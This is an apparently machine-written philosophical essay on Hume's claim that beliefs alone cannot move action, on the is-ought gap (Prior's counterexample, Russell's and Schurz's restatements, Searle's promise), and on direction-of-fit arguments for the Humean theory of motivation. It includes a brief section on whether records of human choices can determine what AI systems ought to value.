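# Why true beliefs alone cannot guide action: Hume's argument and the case that values are computed inside the agent

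## What did Hume claim about belief and action?

David Hume (1711–1776) was a Scottish philosopher who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. On his view, a person can learn any number of facts and work out what causes what without coming to want anything as a result. The wanting has to come from another source, which Hume called "passion". He made this case in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, whose first two books, on the understanding and the passions, appeared in 1739, and whose third, on morals, appeared in 1740. The work was a flop, as Elizabeth Radcliffe notes in *Hume on the Nature of Morality*, but its arguments have since become the usual starting point for the Humean theory of motivation. This theory holds that every action needs a desire as well as a belief and that neither entails the other. Whether Hume himself held it is less clear than its name suggests, and depends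 largely on what he meant by "reason" and by "alone".

### One choice, two agents

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or an animal. A belief is a state that represents things as being a certain way and is mistaken if they are not. A desire is a state that disposes an agent to bring something about or prevent it. Beliefs and desires ordinarily work together, so it is easier to see what each contributes if we hold one fixed and vary the other.

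Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Path A leads to salt with probability 0.9. Path B leads to fruit with probability 0.6. Otherwise each path leads to nothing, and the agent knows all this. Decision theorists describe the agent's beliefs by credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. They describe its preferences by utilities, numbers for how much it favours each outcome. The expected utility of an action is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each:

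EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the agent's credence that o will occur if it does a, and U(o) is the utility of o. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 10 to salt, 2 to fruit and 0 to nothing. Path A then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and path B has 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the agent takes path A. A second agent has the same credences but assigns a utility of 1 to salt and 10 to fruit. For this agent, path A has an expected utility of 0.9 and path B has 6, so it takes path B. The agents choose different paths even though they agree on every fact about the paths and neither has made a mistake.

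Beliefs still affect what an agent does. If the first agent learns that rain has washed away most of the salt, and its credence in finding any drops to 0.1, the expected utility of path A falls to 1 and the agent switches to B. But the news changes its choice only because it already assigned different utilities to salt and fruit. Suppose another agent assigns every outcome the same utility, c. Its credences over the outcomes of any action sum to 1, so every action has expected utility c, whatever the agent believes. Even complete knowledge of both paths would give it no reason to choose one over the other.

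The example illustrates Hume's thought but does not prove it. The formula has a separate term for utilities because decision theorists put one there. Someone who thinks that beliefs about what is good can take the place of desires will reply that the utilities just record more beliefs. Hume had an argument for distinguishing beliefs from desires.

### Why reason alone does not produce action

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Book 2 of the *Treatise*, Hume argues that reason alone can never be a motive to action, and that it can never oppose passion in directing the will. He is responding to a view he takes to be common to most moral philosophy, that reason and passion conflict in directing a person's conduct and that the virtuous person follows reason. His targets included Samuel Clarke. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *David Hume*,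 Clarke thought it as irrational to deny that killing an innocent person is wrong as to deny that three times three is nine.

Hume uses "passion" more broadly than modern English does. He divided the contents of the mind into impressions, which are vivid, and ideas, which are fainter copies of them. Passions are a kind of impression. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he counts desire and aversion, grief and joy, and hope and fear among the passions that pleasure and pain produce directly. Radcliffe gives the example of someone who enjoys looking at a green pasture at sunset and later, thinking of it again, wants to go back. The greenness and the enjoyment are sensations, while the wish to return is a passion. Some passions, such as pride, do not motivate action in Hume's view, but desires and aversions do, and they are the ones that matter here.

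Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration traces relations among ideas, as in mathematics, while the other kind uses experience to infer causes and effects. If neither can motivate a person to act, then reason alone cannot.

Hume argues that demonstrative reasoning, such as arithmetic, does not cause action by itself. A merchant totals his accounts with somebody because he wants to know what single sum will have the same effect, in paying his debt and going to market, as all the separate items together. The arithmetic affects what he does only by correcting his view of causes and effects. Radcliffe gives the modern example of a chemist working out the safe dose of a drug for a patient of a given weight. The calculation is useful only to someone who has the goal of treating the patient.

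Causal reasoning plainly does affect what people do. On Hume's account, roughly, someone who expects pleasure or pain from an object feels drawn to it or repelled by it, and the feeling spreads to whatever she thinks would cause or prevent the object. Reasoning finds these connections, so when her reasoning changes, her actions do too. But the impulse, Hume says, "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". If we are indifferent to both a cause and its effect, he argues, it can never "in the least concern us to know" that one produces the other. Charles Pigden, in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, gives the example of a merchant who no longer cares whether his business is ruined. He may know exactly what payment would appease his creditors, but like the agent with equal utilities at the fork, he will not be moved by what he knows.

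Pigden accepts this point about indifference but thinks Humeans go too far when they conclude that a causal belief moves only a person who already has a desire it serves. Suppose someone watching television hears from a companion that there is beer in the fridge. He had no desire for beer until then, but he is the sort of person, at least this evening, who comes to want a cold beer when he hears of one. Pigden calls this a disposition to acquire desires. A taste for chocolate is another such disposition, since it is a tendency to want chocolate when some turns up rather than a wish for a certain daily intake.

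Pigden also cites Bertrand Russell, who began Euclid at eleven and later compared the experience to first love, and Thomas Hobbes, who fell in love with geometry at forty after coming across Euclid's proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Both men acquired new desires from demonstrative reasoning, which Hume thought the least able to motivate anyone, and they did not want geometry as a means to something they already wanted. Pigden takes another example from Hume's critic Thomas Reid. Most adults want their own long-term good, usually for its own sake. Nobody is born with this desire, because a person must first conceive of herself as someone who lasts through time. The desire seems to arise once she has the right beliefs.

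These are good objections to the thesis that every new desire grows out of an older one. They are much weaker objections to the claim that facts alone don't move an agent. Most people who read Euclid don't fall in love with geometry, and many people can hear about the beer and stay on the sofa. Something about the person besides his beliefs has to explain the difference. Pigden allows that the thesis may survive in a weaker form, in which no belief produces a new desire or an action without either a desire or a disposition to acquire one.

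Pigden, in his introduction to *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, takes Hume's claim that reason cannot move us to be a causal claim about how human minds work. It can hardly be a truth of logic, because Hume's own theory of causation allows that, as far as our concepts can show, anything might cause anything. If Pigden is right, evidence about minds could count against the claim.

### Why reason cannot oppose a passion

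Hume treats the second thesis as a consequence of the first. Suppose a person feels an impulse to do something and something holds her back. Only an impulse in the other direction could do that. If reason supplied the contrary impulse, then on some other occasion, with no passion in the way, the same impulse would have produced an action. But reason alone produces no actions. So whatever holds her back is not reason. From this comes his best-known sentence, that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". (He adds a separate argument, that passions represent nothing and so cannot conflict with the truth.)

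Pigden's reconstruction makes Hume's argument easier to assess by distinguishing two ways a desire can be opposed. It can conflict with another desire, or with a belief that undercuts a belief on which the desire depends. Reason can supply the undercutting belief but not the rival desire, so it cannot oppose a desire that depends on no false belief.

Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole ...". Nor is it contrary to reason to accept one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease, or to prefer what one admits is a lesser good to a greater one. On his view, people can still condemn such preferences, but they must do so on grounds other than reason.

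The rule of maximising expected utility requires at least that agents take suitable means to what they want. Some interpreters think that reason, as Hume understands it, requires the same, while others think it requires nothing of actions at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume never explicitly settles whether failing to take the known means to one's end is contrary to reason, and his list of shocking preferences does not include that case.

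### What reason does do, and what people mistake for it

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3, Hume still allows reason two ways of influencing conduct. Through reason we can learn that a proper object of some passion exists, which excites that passion, and we can discover how to get what we want.

Hume illustrates both errors with a piece of fruit. A man wants the fruit because it looks delicious from a distance, but it tastes bad. He then chooses a way of reaching it that will not work. Hume insists that no third kind of error can enter into reasoning about action. In the earlier section, he says that when someone corrects the man about the taste, his longing stops without a struggle because it rested on the mistaken belief. Strictly speaking, Hume says, only the judgement was unreasonable.

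Pigden adds a case that fits neither description well. Someone wants to have a good time tonight and decides that seeing *The Dark Knight* would be one. Seeing the film would be the good time itself, not a means to it. Here a belief specifies what the person wants in more detail, which is a larger role than showing how to get it, but the person still has to want a good time in the first place.

Hume held that when people seem to resist a passion by reasoning, they are mistaking a calm passion for reason. Some passions are so calm that we hardly feel them. They include instincts such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children, along with a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. Reasoning also involves little feeling, so people who go by how things feel confuse the two. For example, a woman who has given up smoking turns down a cigarette because she knows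 it is bad for her, and she feels that reason has won. According to Pigden, she acts on the belief that smoking can kill together with a calm desire to live a long and healthy life. Her craving feels more intense but has less effect. Radcliffe also distinguishes how violent a passion feels from how strongly it motivates. For Hume, strength of mind is the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones, and nobody has it so constantly as never to give in.

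The same answer covers prudence. The philosopher John Rawls, whom Pigden quotes, explained Hume's view as saying that knowledge of our future passions does not move us now unless it connects with some passion we have now. A young worker who knows that she will badly want a pension in forty years saves for it only if she already cares what happens to her later self.

This reply is plausible but hard to test. Hume concedes that we know calm passions more by their effects than by feeling them, so introspection cannot show whether the smoker acted from a calm desire or from her belief alone. A determined Humean could explain any apparent counterexample by positing a calm desire. Comparing people helps a little. Two smokers may be equally convinced that cigarettes kill, yet only one of them stops. This could be because the other lacks a desire that the belief needs to produce action, but a difference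 in the strength of their cravings would also explain it.

### From motivation to morals

In Book 3 Hume uses this result to argue against the rationalists. He holds that moral opinions influence what people do. Their sense of duty governs them, and the thought that an act would be unjust deters them; otherwise there would be no point in teaching morality. Since reason alone has no such influence, and an "active principle can never be founded on an inactive", Hume concludes that the rules of morality "are not conclusions of our reason". The word "alone" matters again here, since Hume never denies that we need reason to find out what somebody did and what came of it.

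Hume's argument is weaker than it looks. Pigden points out that the evidence for its opening premise applies equally to ordinary factual beliefs. There would be no point in printing on cigarette packets that smoking kills if the information had no influence on conduct, yet everyone agrees that this belief moves people because they do not want to die. Moral opinions might work in the same way. Parents teach children what is right and also work hard to make them want to do it. Hume's conclusion requires moral opinions to move people by themselves, without that acquired desire, and Pigden finds no argument for this in the text.

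Hume's argument also has a structural problem. In *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'*, Constantine Sandis repeats a parody by the philosopher Francis Snare: no sort of fish interests me; trout do interest me; so trout are not fish. The argument is valid, but anyone who knows that trout are fish will reject the first premise, with trout as the counterexample. A rationalist can respond to Hume in the same way. If moral opinions come from reason and move people by themselves, then reason is not inert. Hume cannot rule this out just by repeating that reason is inert. He has to rely on his argument in Book 2, where he surveyed mathematical and causal reasoning without considering whether moral judgement might be a further kind.

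### Can beliefs about coming pleasure produce desires?

A more awkward difficulty comes from Hume himself. In *Of the influence of belief*, a section of Book 1, he asks how thoughts of pleasure and pain affect us. Actual pleasures and pains always move us, but mere thoughts of them often do not. If every such thought moved us, we would never have a moment's peace, because these thoughts drift through the mind constantly. But if none did, we would see disasters coming and do nothing to avoid them. Hume's answer is that when we believe a pleasure or pain is real or on its way, the idea of it acts on the passions much as the pleasure or pain itself would, though less strongly.

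That sounds very much like a belief producing a desire. An agent comes to believe that the fruit down path B will taste sweet, and the belief makes it want the fruit. No earlier desire appears in this account. Even the argument of Book 2 starts from "the prospect of pain or pleasure", and a prospect looks like a kind of belief.

Many recent interpreters accept the point and conclude that Hume never meant to say that beliefs are inert, but they differ over what he did mean. According to Radcliffe's survey, Rachel Cohon takes him to deny that the process of reasoning can motivate, but not that the beliefs it produces can. David Owen takes the faculty of reason to be what is inert. P. J. E. Kail thinks that beliefs about good and evil can motivate because they contain representations of pleasure and pain. On Sandis's reading, only beliefs that come from reason alone are inert, and Hume thinks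 of belief in general as a kind of feeling, so it is unsurprising that a belief can move someone.

Radcliffe defends the traditional reading. Hume says that reason *alone* does not move us, which implies that it does so with help. But a belief can combine with a desire to produce an action, whereas a faculty or a process cannot. So if "reason" has one meaning throughout the argument, it should mean belief. She also cites Hume's later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), which says that the "inferences and conclusions of the understanding" have no hold on the affections by themselves. Conclusions are products of reasoning, so Cohon's distinction does not help with that passage.

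Radcliffe traces the desire for a future pleasure to past pleasures. Someone who thinks of a cool drink on a hot day wants one because she has enjoyed cool drinks before, and that enjoyment left her with a desire for things of that sort. When she learns that a new drink has the same features, this belief extends her existing desire to the new drink but does not create the desire. The explanation suits the many desires that people acquire by experience. It need not cover instincts, such as hunger and kindness to children, which Hume also recognises and which do not start from any remembered pleasure. It is harder to reconcile with Book 1, where Hume says that belief itself influences the passions.

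Pigden tries to solve the problem by considering pleasure that is already present. A man bites into his toast and mussels, finds them delicious and takes another bite. The taste prompts the second bite, and the belief that the mussels taste good merely accompanies it. This account works for the pleasure he is already feeling, but not obviously for the pleasure he expects from mussels he has yet to order, which is the kind Book 1 discusses.

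On the text alone, the critics seem to have a fair case that Hume lets some beliefs produce desires. But those beliefs are all about the agent's own pleasure and pain, and Hume opens the discussion by calling the perception of pain and pleasure "the chief spring and moving principle" of the mind's actions. The same information would produce no desire in a creature that could feel neither. So Hume may not have held the strict thesis that every desire needs an earlier desire, but the looser thesis, that facts move only an agent who is already built to respond to some of them, holds on either reading.

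### Four claims under one name

Philosophers have attached Hume's name to at least four different claims, and readers often slide from one to another.

- The claim about motivation is that no belief moves an agent to act without a desire, or something that does a desire's work.
- The claim about inference is that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. This is the is-ought gap, which takes its name from the last paragraph of the section on morals.
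- The claim about truth is that value judgements do not state facts, and so are neither true nor false in the ordinary sense. Its name is non-cognitivism.
- The claim about where value is says that nothing is good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or feels about it. Value realists deny this.

One of the two claims could be true and the other false, unless we add premises that someone could reasonably reject.

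In *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, Eggers sets out Russ Shafer-Landau's version of the argument from morals. It starts from the claim that beliefs neither motivate nor generate anything that does. The conclusion that moral judgements are not beliefs follows only if we add that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is necessarily motivated, to some extent, to do it. Without this premise, a moral judgement can be an ordinary belief that moves people who want to do what is right and does not move others, just as the true warning on a cigarette packet moves only people who care about the harm it describes.

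Judgements about value can be true or false even if value is located in the agent. Hume compares vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which the science of his day located in the perceiver. But "this rose is red" is true of some roses and false of others, even if redness is only a power to produce a certain sensation in people with normal sight. Pigden thinks Hume meant the same for virtue. On this reading, to call an act virtuous is to say that a suitably placed observer would approve of it, which is either true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Hume says that a judgement does not come from reason alone, he does not mean that it cannot be true, because he thinks that some beliefs come directly from the senses.

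Someone can accept the claim about motivation without accepting the claim about where value is located, and vice versa. A value realist could accept only the first, holding that cruelty is bad whatever anyone feels about it, but that a person may know this and not care. Someone who follows Hume's Book 1 could accept only the second, holding that things are good only because of the pleasure they give to creatures like us, and that a belief about coming pleasure is enough to produce a desire for it.

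The claim about inference concerns which conclusions follow from which premises, while the claim about motivation concerns causes and effects in a mind. A person might validly deduce that she ought to give to charity and feel no inclination to do it, or be moved to give by the sight of a hungry child without deducing anything. The is-ought gap can also be explained without non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are neither true nor false. Non-cognitivism does help to explain the gap if we also assume that a valid argument cannot introduce something new in its conclusion, but that assumption explains the gap by itself. In *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose*, Pigden points out that premises that do not mention hedgehogs yield no substantive conclusion about hedgehogs, even though statements about hedgehogs are as true or false as any others.

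## Can a conclusion about what to do follow from facts alone?

Hume's remarks on "is" and "ought" fill a single paragraph, which he added to the end of his case against the moral rationalists. He writes that in every system of morality he has met with, the author reasons for a while in the ordinary way, proving that God exists or observing how people behave. Then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought" instead of an "is". Hume thinks authors should explain this change, though he says they rarely do. They should also give a reason for what "seems altogether inconceivable", namely how the relation expressed by "ought" can be deduced from others that are entirely different from it. He adds that paying attention to the change would overturn all the "vulgar systems of morality".

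Read literally, Hume only asks for an explanation of how moral conclusions follow from facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant twentieth-century reading was the much stronger claim that no evaluative conclusion validly follows from purely factual premises. Some interpreters think he meant only that demonstrative reasoning cannot take us from facts to evaluative conclusions, which leaves room for probable reasoning. Others think he was explaining how people first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice. On this reading, people need feelings of approval and disapproval to acquire these ideas, but they can then draw moral conclusions from facts about how a trait affects observers' feelings. Hume often draws such conclusions himself.

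The preceding pages lend the narrower readings some support. There Hume compares a child who kills a parent with a sapling that grows taller than its parent oak and destroys it. The relations are the same in both cases, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume argues that the wickedness of parricide therefore cannot lie in such relations, and he ends the paragraph on "is" and "ought" with the same point about vice and virtue in general. But he also calls the deduction inconceivable and expects whole systems to collapse once people notice it, so he hardly thought a good explanation would be found.

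Whatever Hume meant, philosophers now discuss the logical thesis that no consistent set of purely descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion when they cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. Descriptive statements are about how things are, and normative ones are about how things ought to be or what someone ought to do. The premises must be consistent because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. Someone who accepts the thesis denies only that facts alone entail what she ought to do, and can still treat them as evidence about it.

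### Prior's counterexample

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior, himself a New Zealander, tried to refute the thesis with nothing but elementary logic. Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, reduces Prior's argument to two inferences:

- Tea-drinking is common in England. Therefore, either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- Tea-drinking is not common in England. But either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

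Both arguments are valid. If a statement is true, then adding "or" and any other statement to it gives another true statement. If at least one of two statements is true and the first is false, the second must be true.

If the "or" sentence is normative, the first inference goes from a fact about tea to a normative conclusion. If it is descriptive, the second inference goes from two descriptive premises to a plainly normative conclusion. Either way, an "ought" follows from an "is". Other critics of the thesis had to persuade readers that some disputed sentence was descriptive or that it was normative. Prior's argument works however readers classify the sentence, and Wolf (2015), in *Where the Reasons Come From*, thinks this is why it is so powerful.

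Greg Restall and Gillian Russell (2010) try to avoid the problem by classing the "or" sentence as neither factual nor normative. They count a sentence as normative only if a change in what is ideal could always make it false. But the "or" sentence amounts to "if tea-drinking is not common in England, all New Zealanders ought to be shot", which is just the kind of normative premise someone would need to get from a fact about English tea-drinking to that conclusion about New Zealanders. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's* "Barriers to Implication", adds that "Every citizen ought to vote" also fails their test, apparently because it is trivially true where there are no citizens, whatever the ideals are.

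### Three ways to restate the thesis

Nobody thinks that the popularity of tea bears on how to treat New Zealanders, so defenders of the thesis have tried to explain what is wrong with Prior's inferences. Pigden starts from the idea that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not in its premises. Prior's first inference looks like a counterexample to this too. But we can replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs", or any other predicate, and the inference remains valid. Pigden calls a term vacuous in a conclusion if we can replace it in this way. He restates the thesis to say that moral terms never appear non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument unless they also appear in the premises. The second inference is consistent with this because one of its premises already contains "ought".

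This works only if "ought" is not a logical word like "not" or "all", since logical words can appear in a conclusion without appearing in the premises. Many logicians do treat it as one in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* gives the example of deducing that something is permitted from the premise that it is necessary. Replacing "permitted" with "forbidden" makes that argument invalid. Pigden has to deny that deontic logic is logic in the strict sense, which seems a large concession.

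In work from the 1990s, Gerhard Schurz accepts deontic logic and proves, for a wide range of such logics, that if only the conclusion of a valid argument contains an "ought", we can replace whatever the "ought" governs and the argument will still be valid. If tea is popular, it follows that either tea is popular or New Zealanders ought to be shot, but it also follows that either tea is popular or they ought to be pampered, so the conclusion gives no guidance about New Zealanders. His proof depends on a list of normative expressions, however, and Russell objects that the two sides often disagree about what belongs on it.

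Russell's own version does not rely on a list. She uses models, each containing a set of possible worlds, of which one is actual and some are ideal. "It ought to be that A" is true in a model when A is true at every ideal world. Suppose a model has just two worlds. In the actual one, the English drink tea and New Zealanders are alive and well. In the other, all New Zealanders have been shot dead. If the second is the only ideal world, then "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" is true. If we make the first the only ideal world instead, that sentence becomes false, while "The English drink tea" stays true. Russell counts a sentence as normative if, in at least one model, changing which worlds are ideal turns it from true to false, and as descriptive if no such change ever does.

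Suppose that descriptive premises are all true in some model, and that changing which worlds count as ideal would make the conclusion false. The premises stay true after the change because they are descriptive, so the changed model has true premises and a false conclusion, and the argument is invalid. Descriptive premises can therefore entail a normative conclusion only where the conclusion holds whichever worlds count as ideal.

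Prior's first inference is a case of that kind. Wherever tea-drinking is common, the "or" sentence is true no matter what is ideal. In the second inference, the premises taken together are not descriptive, because where tea-drinking is rare, the truth of the "or" sentence depends entirely on what is ideal.

The exception also covers some more serious arguments. In 1964 George Mavrodes pointed out that if "ought" implies "can", then "she cannot do it" entails "it is not the case that she ought to do it". Russell accepts this inference. If an act occurs at no possible world, it occurs at no ideal world either, whichever worlds are ideal. So the fact that nobody could perform an act can rule out a duty to perform it. But if two sets of ideals both fit the facts and give different answers about whether somebody ought to act, the facts entail neither answer.

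This conclusion is weaker than the one people often want from Hume. Many philosophers think that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect, so the non-moral facts somehow determine the moral ones. Pigden thinks this is compatible with the thesis, because a statement linking certain facts to a certain duty might be true, and even necessarily true, without being a truth of logic. A deduction would still need that statement as a premise. The thesis does not support non-cognitivism either, as Pigden's point about hedgehogs already suggested. Russell's proof also shows that we cannot deduce general statements from particular ones, or statements about the future from statements about the past, yet nobody concludes from this that statements about the future lack a truth value.

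Wolf doubts that any of the versions he examined captures ordinary moral talk. He gives the example of inferring that Lois ought to give to charity from the premise that "ought to" names the relation between Lois and giving to charity. The premise mentions the word "ought" but does not use it, so it counts as descriptive under both Pigden's test and Schurz's. Wolf agrees that the premise is really normative, and concludes that sorting sentences by their vocabulary gives the wrong result. That seems right, but the example is a weaker objection to Russell's later version, because the premise's truth would depend on what is ideal.

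### Searle's promise

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to cross the gap with an everyday example. His derivation has five steps, and each one after the first needs some further premises:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay. In the right conditions, anyone who utters those words makes a promise, and the conditions are right. Both men are conscious and speak English, for instance, and Jones is not joking or acting in a play.
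3. So Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay, since that is what promising is, by definition.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay. Other things being equal, people have the obligations they take on. Things would not be equal if Smith had released him.
5. So Jones ought to pay. Other things being equal, people ought to do what they are under an obligation to do, though a prior obligation might override this one.

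Searle claims that all the added premises are empirical facts, definitions or descriptions of how people use words. He admits that deciding whether other things are equal often requires a value judgement, but not always, because sometimes there is no reason for Jones not to pay. If a critic still objects that the phrase "other things being equal" hides a value judgement, Searle can move it into the conclusion, which then reads "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" and still contains an "ought".

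The best-known reply is that the derivation works only for people who accept the institution of promising. Antony Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, compares "promise" with words such as "infidel". There may be factual conditions for applying such a word, but people who reject the attitude that goes with it will not use it without some sign of reservation. Similarly, an outsider could report that Jones did what people who accept promising call "promising". This would be odd, since hardly anyone wants to live without promises, but it would not be a logical mistake. For Flew, the derivation becomes normative at step 2, when we say without reservation that Jones promised.

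Grünberg, in *An Analysis of John R. Searle's How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, finds the problem in the same place, the premise that connects Jones's words to a promise. If the premise only describes English usage, it establishes that Jones did what English speakers call promising, and the derivation shows only that, according to them, Jones ought to pay. If the premise is true by definition, then so is the statement that anyone who utters those words in those conditions ought to pay. Someone who denied this would be misusing English, and a moral fault would be only a linguistic mistake. Grünberg concludes that the premise is a value judgement.

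Searle anticipated much of this. He distinguishes questions within an institution from questions about whether to have it at all. He says "Ought one to keep one's promises?" is as empty as "Are triangles three-sided?" when asked within the institution of promising. He also grants that an anthropologist could make a parallel argument about what "they" call promising, but denies that this shows anything wrong with the original argument.

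He is right that a parallel argument refutes nothing by itself. But the thesis concerns what follows from the facts for anyone, including people outside the practice. An outsider can accept every fact about what Jones said and how English speakers respond to such words, and still deny, without contradicting himself, that Jones ought to pay. Searle's case would be stronger if a community's acceptance of a practice could by itself create obligations. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued that it can, but that is a substantial claim about obligation, and hard to see as just part of what "promise" means.

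### The umbrella and the tortoise

The thesis applies to practical advice as much as to morals. Suppose somebody reasons that you want to stay dry and an umbrella will keep you dry, so you ought to take an umbrella. Both premises are descriptive, including the first, which reports that you have a want. The conclusion follows only if we add a principle linking wants to action, such as "people ought to do what will get them what they want, unless they have a more important reason not to".

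If "you ought to" only means "it would serve your purpose to", the conclusion follows without any such principle, but it is then just another descriptive statement. In that sense, a poisoner whose victim has survived "ought" to have used a larger dose, and we can agree with that without advising anyone to do it. The rule of maximising expected utility has the same status as the umbrella principle. An agent's credences and utilities determine which action has the highest expected utility, but it is a further claim that the agent ought to take that action.

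Now suppose the agent believes the principle too. It believes that it wants to be dry, that an umbrella will keep it dry, and that it ought to take the means to what it wants. Will it pick up the umbrella?

A conclusion about what to do does not follow from those three sentences. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept Euclid's conclusion that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to each other. The Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that the two sides are equal to the same thing, but does not yet accept the conclusion. Achilles asks it to grant a third statement, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this and still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles then adds a fourth statement, that if the first three are true the conclusion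 must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and Achilles is still writing down such statements when the narrator returns months later.

Achilles treats a rule of inference as though it were another premise. But following a rule means doing something with the premises, and adding more premises doesn't do that. Similarly, we can give the agent with the umbrella the sentence "if I accept these three, I should conclude that I ought to take the umbrella", and then "if I conclude that I ought to take it, I should take it". The agent can believe all five sentences and still walk out into the rain without it. However many such sentences we add, the agent has to be built so that it moves from what it believes to a conclusion, and from the conclusion to reaching for the umbrella.

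Carroll's story supports the claim that an agent needs something besides the sentences it accepts, but not that the missing ingredient is a desire. The Tortoise fails to draw a conclusion about triangles, where no desire seems to be at issue, and a rationalist can say that being rational just is being disposed to draw such conclusions.

It also separates two gaps that people easily confuse. The is-ought gap is between statements, and a normative premise closes it. In the umbrella case, "People ought to take the means to what they want" is such a premise, if it is true. The second gap is between accepting statements and acting, and no additional statement, normative or not, closes it.

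### Can records of choices tell an AI system what to value?

Developers often try to align AI systems with human values by training them on records of what people choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that such records are not enough to determine what a system ought to value. The same recorded choice could come from a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, a wish to conform, a misunderstanding of the options or an attempt to influence what the system does later. Spizzirri thinks more records would not help, because they show only what people chose and not what they ought to have chosen.

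One objection is that developers don't need to derive values from data alone, because they can assume a normative framework and use the data to fill in the details. In assistance games, for instance, developers assume that a person has a utility function, and the system learns about it by interacting with her. Spizzirri answers that the gap between facts and values remains, because developers who model a person's values as a utility function have already taken a stand on a normative question. He also thinks the model is wrong, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

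The objection seems stronger than this answer allows. The thesis itself requires a normative premise, so a method that openly adds one commits no fallacy. Spizzirri's examples also mix a factual question with a normative one. Developers could investigate whether a choice came from a whim or a commitment by asking people for their reasons or watching what they choose on other days. But whether the system ought to give more weight to commitments is a normative question, and Spizzirri is right that more data about choices will not answer it by itself. Somebody has to supply a premise such as "the system ought to do what people would want on reflection" and defend it on other grounds.

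## Does every action need a desire as well as a belief?

Carroll's Tortoise needed something besides the statements it had accepted. According to the Humean theory of motivation, an agent needs a desire, separate from its beliefs, in order to act. A woman who walks to the shop for milk wants milk and believes the shop sells it. If she held the same belief but did not want milk, she would stay at home.

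The Humean theory of motivation concerns motivating reasons, which explain why a person acted. Normative reasons count in favour of an action whether or not they motivate anyone. *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Holton 2009) illustrates the difference with a man standing on another person's foot. He has a normative reason to get off. But if he wants to hurt the other person and believes that he is doing so, this desire and belief are his motivating reason for staying. A Humean about motivation can still say that he ought to move, whatever he wants.

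### Smith's argument from goals

The philosopher Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gave the best-known modern argument for the theory. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, sets it out in three premises:

1. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state with which the world must fit.
3. Being in a state with which the world must fit is desiring.

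It follows that having a motivating reason involves having a desire. Premise 1 is hard to deny. If the woman had no goal in walking to the shop, she might be sleepwalking, but she would not be going there for a reason. Premise 2 is about what a goal is. The lack of milk in her kitchen doesn't make her goal of having some there mistaken. To achieve it, she has to change what is in the kitchen. Most of the dispute is about premise 3, that only desires are like this, and about what "fit" means in it.

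The idea of fit goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up with the same words. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains, when a list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes what is in the basket, while the detective changes his list. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they should match the world, whereas desires are like the shopping list because an agent who has one tries to make the world match it.

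Smith made this metaphor more exact by explaining direction of fit in terms of what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not so, while a desire that it be so tends to last and disposes the person to bring it about. Suppose the woman believes there is milk in the fridge, then opens the door and sees none. Her belief will tend to disappear. But if she *wants* there to be milk in the fridge, her desire will tend to remain and dispose her to go and get some.

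### Does direction of fit separate beliefs from desires?

Smith's account has trouble with some ordinary beliefs. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, imagines drawing two lines of equal length on a board and then adding the marks of the Müller-Lyer illusion. One line now looks longer to him, but he still believes they are equal and has no tendency to stop believing it. Smith could reply that only perceptions the person accepts as accurate should count. But to accept a perception as accurate is to believe something, and belief is what Smith was trying to explain.

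Some desires don't behave as Smith says either. Law cites the economist Amartya Sen's report that Indian women rated their health better than men did, though the women's health was no better. Sen suggested that the women knew they were less likely to get health care and had become content with less. Gibbons describes a fan who hopes his team won last night. When he hears on the radio that it lost, he stops hoping and doesn't try to change the result.

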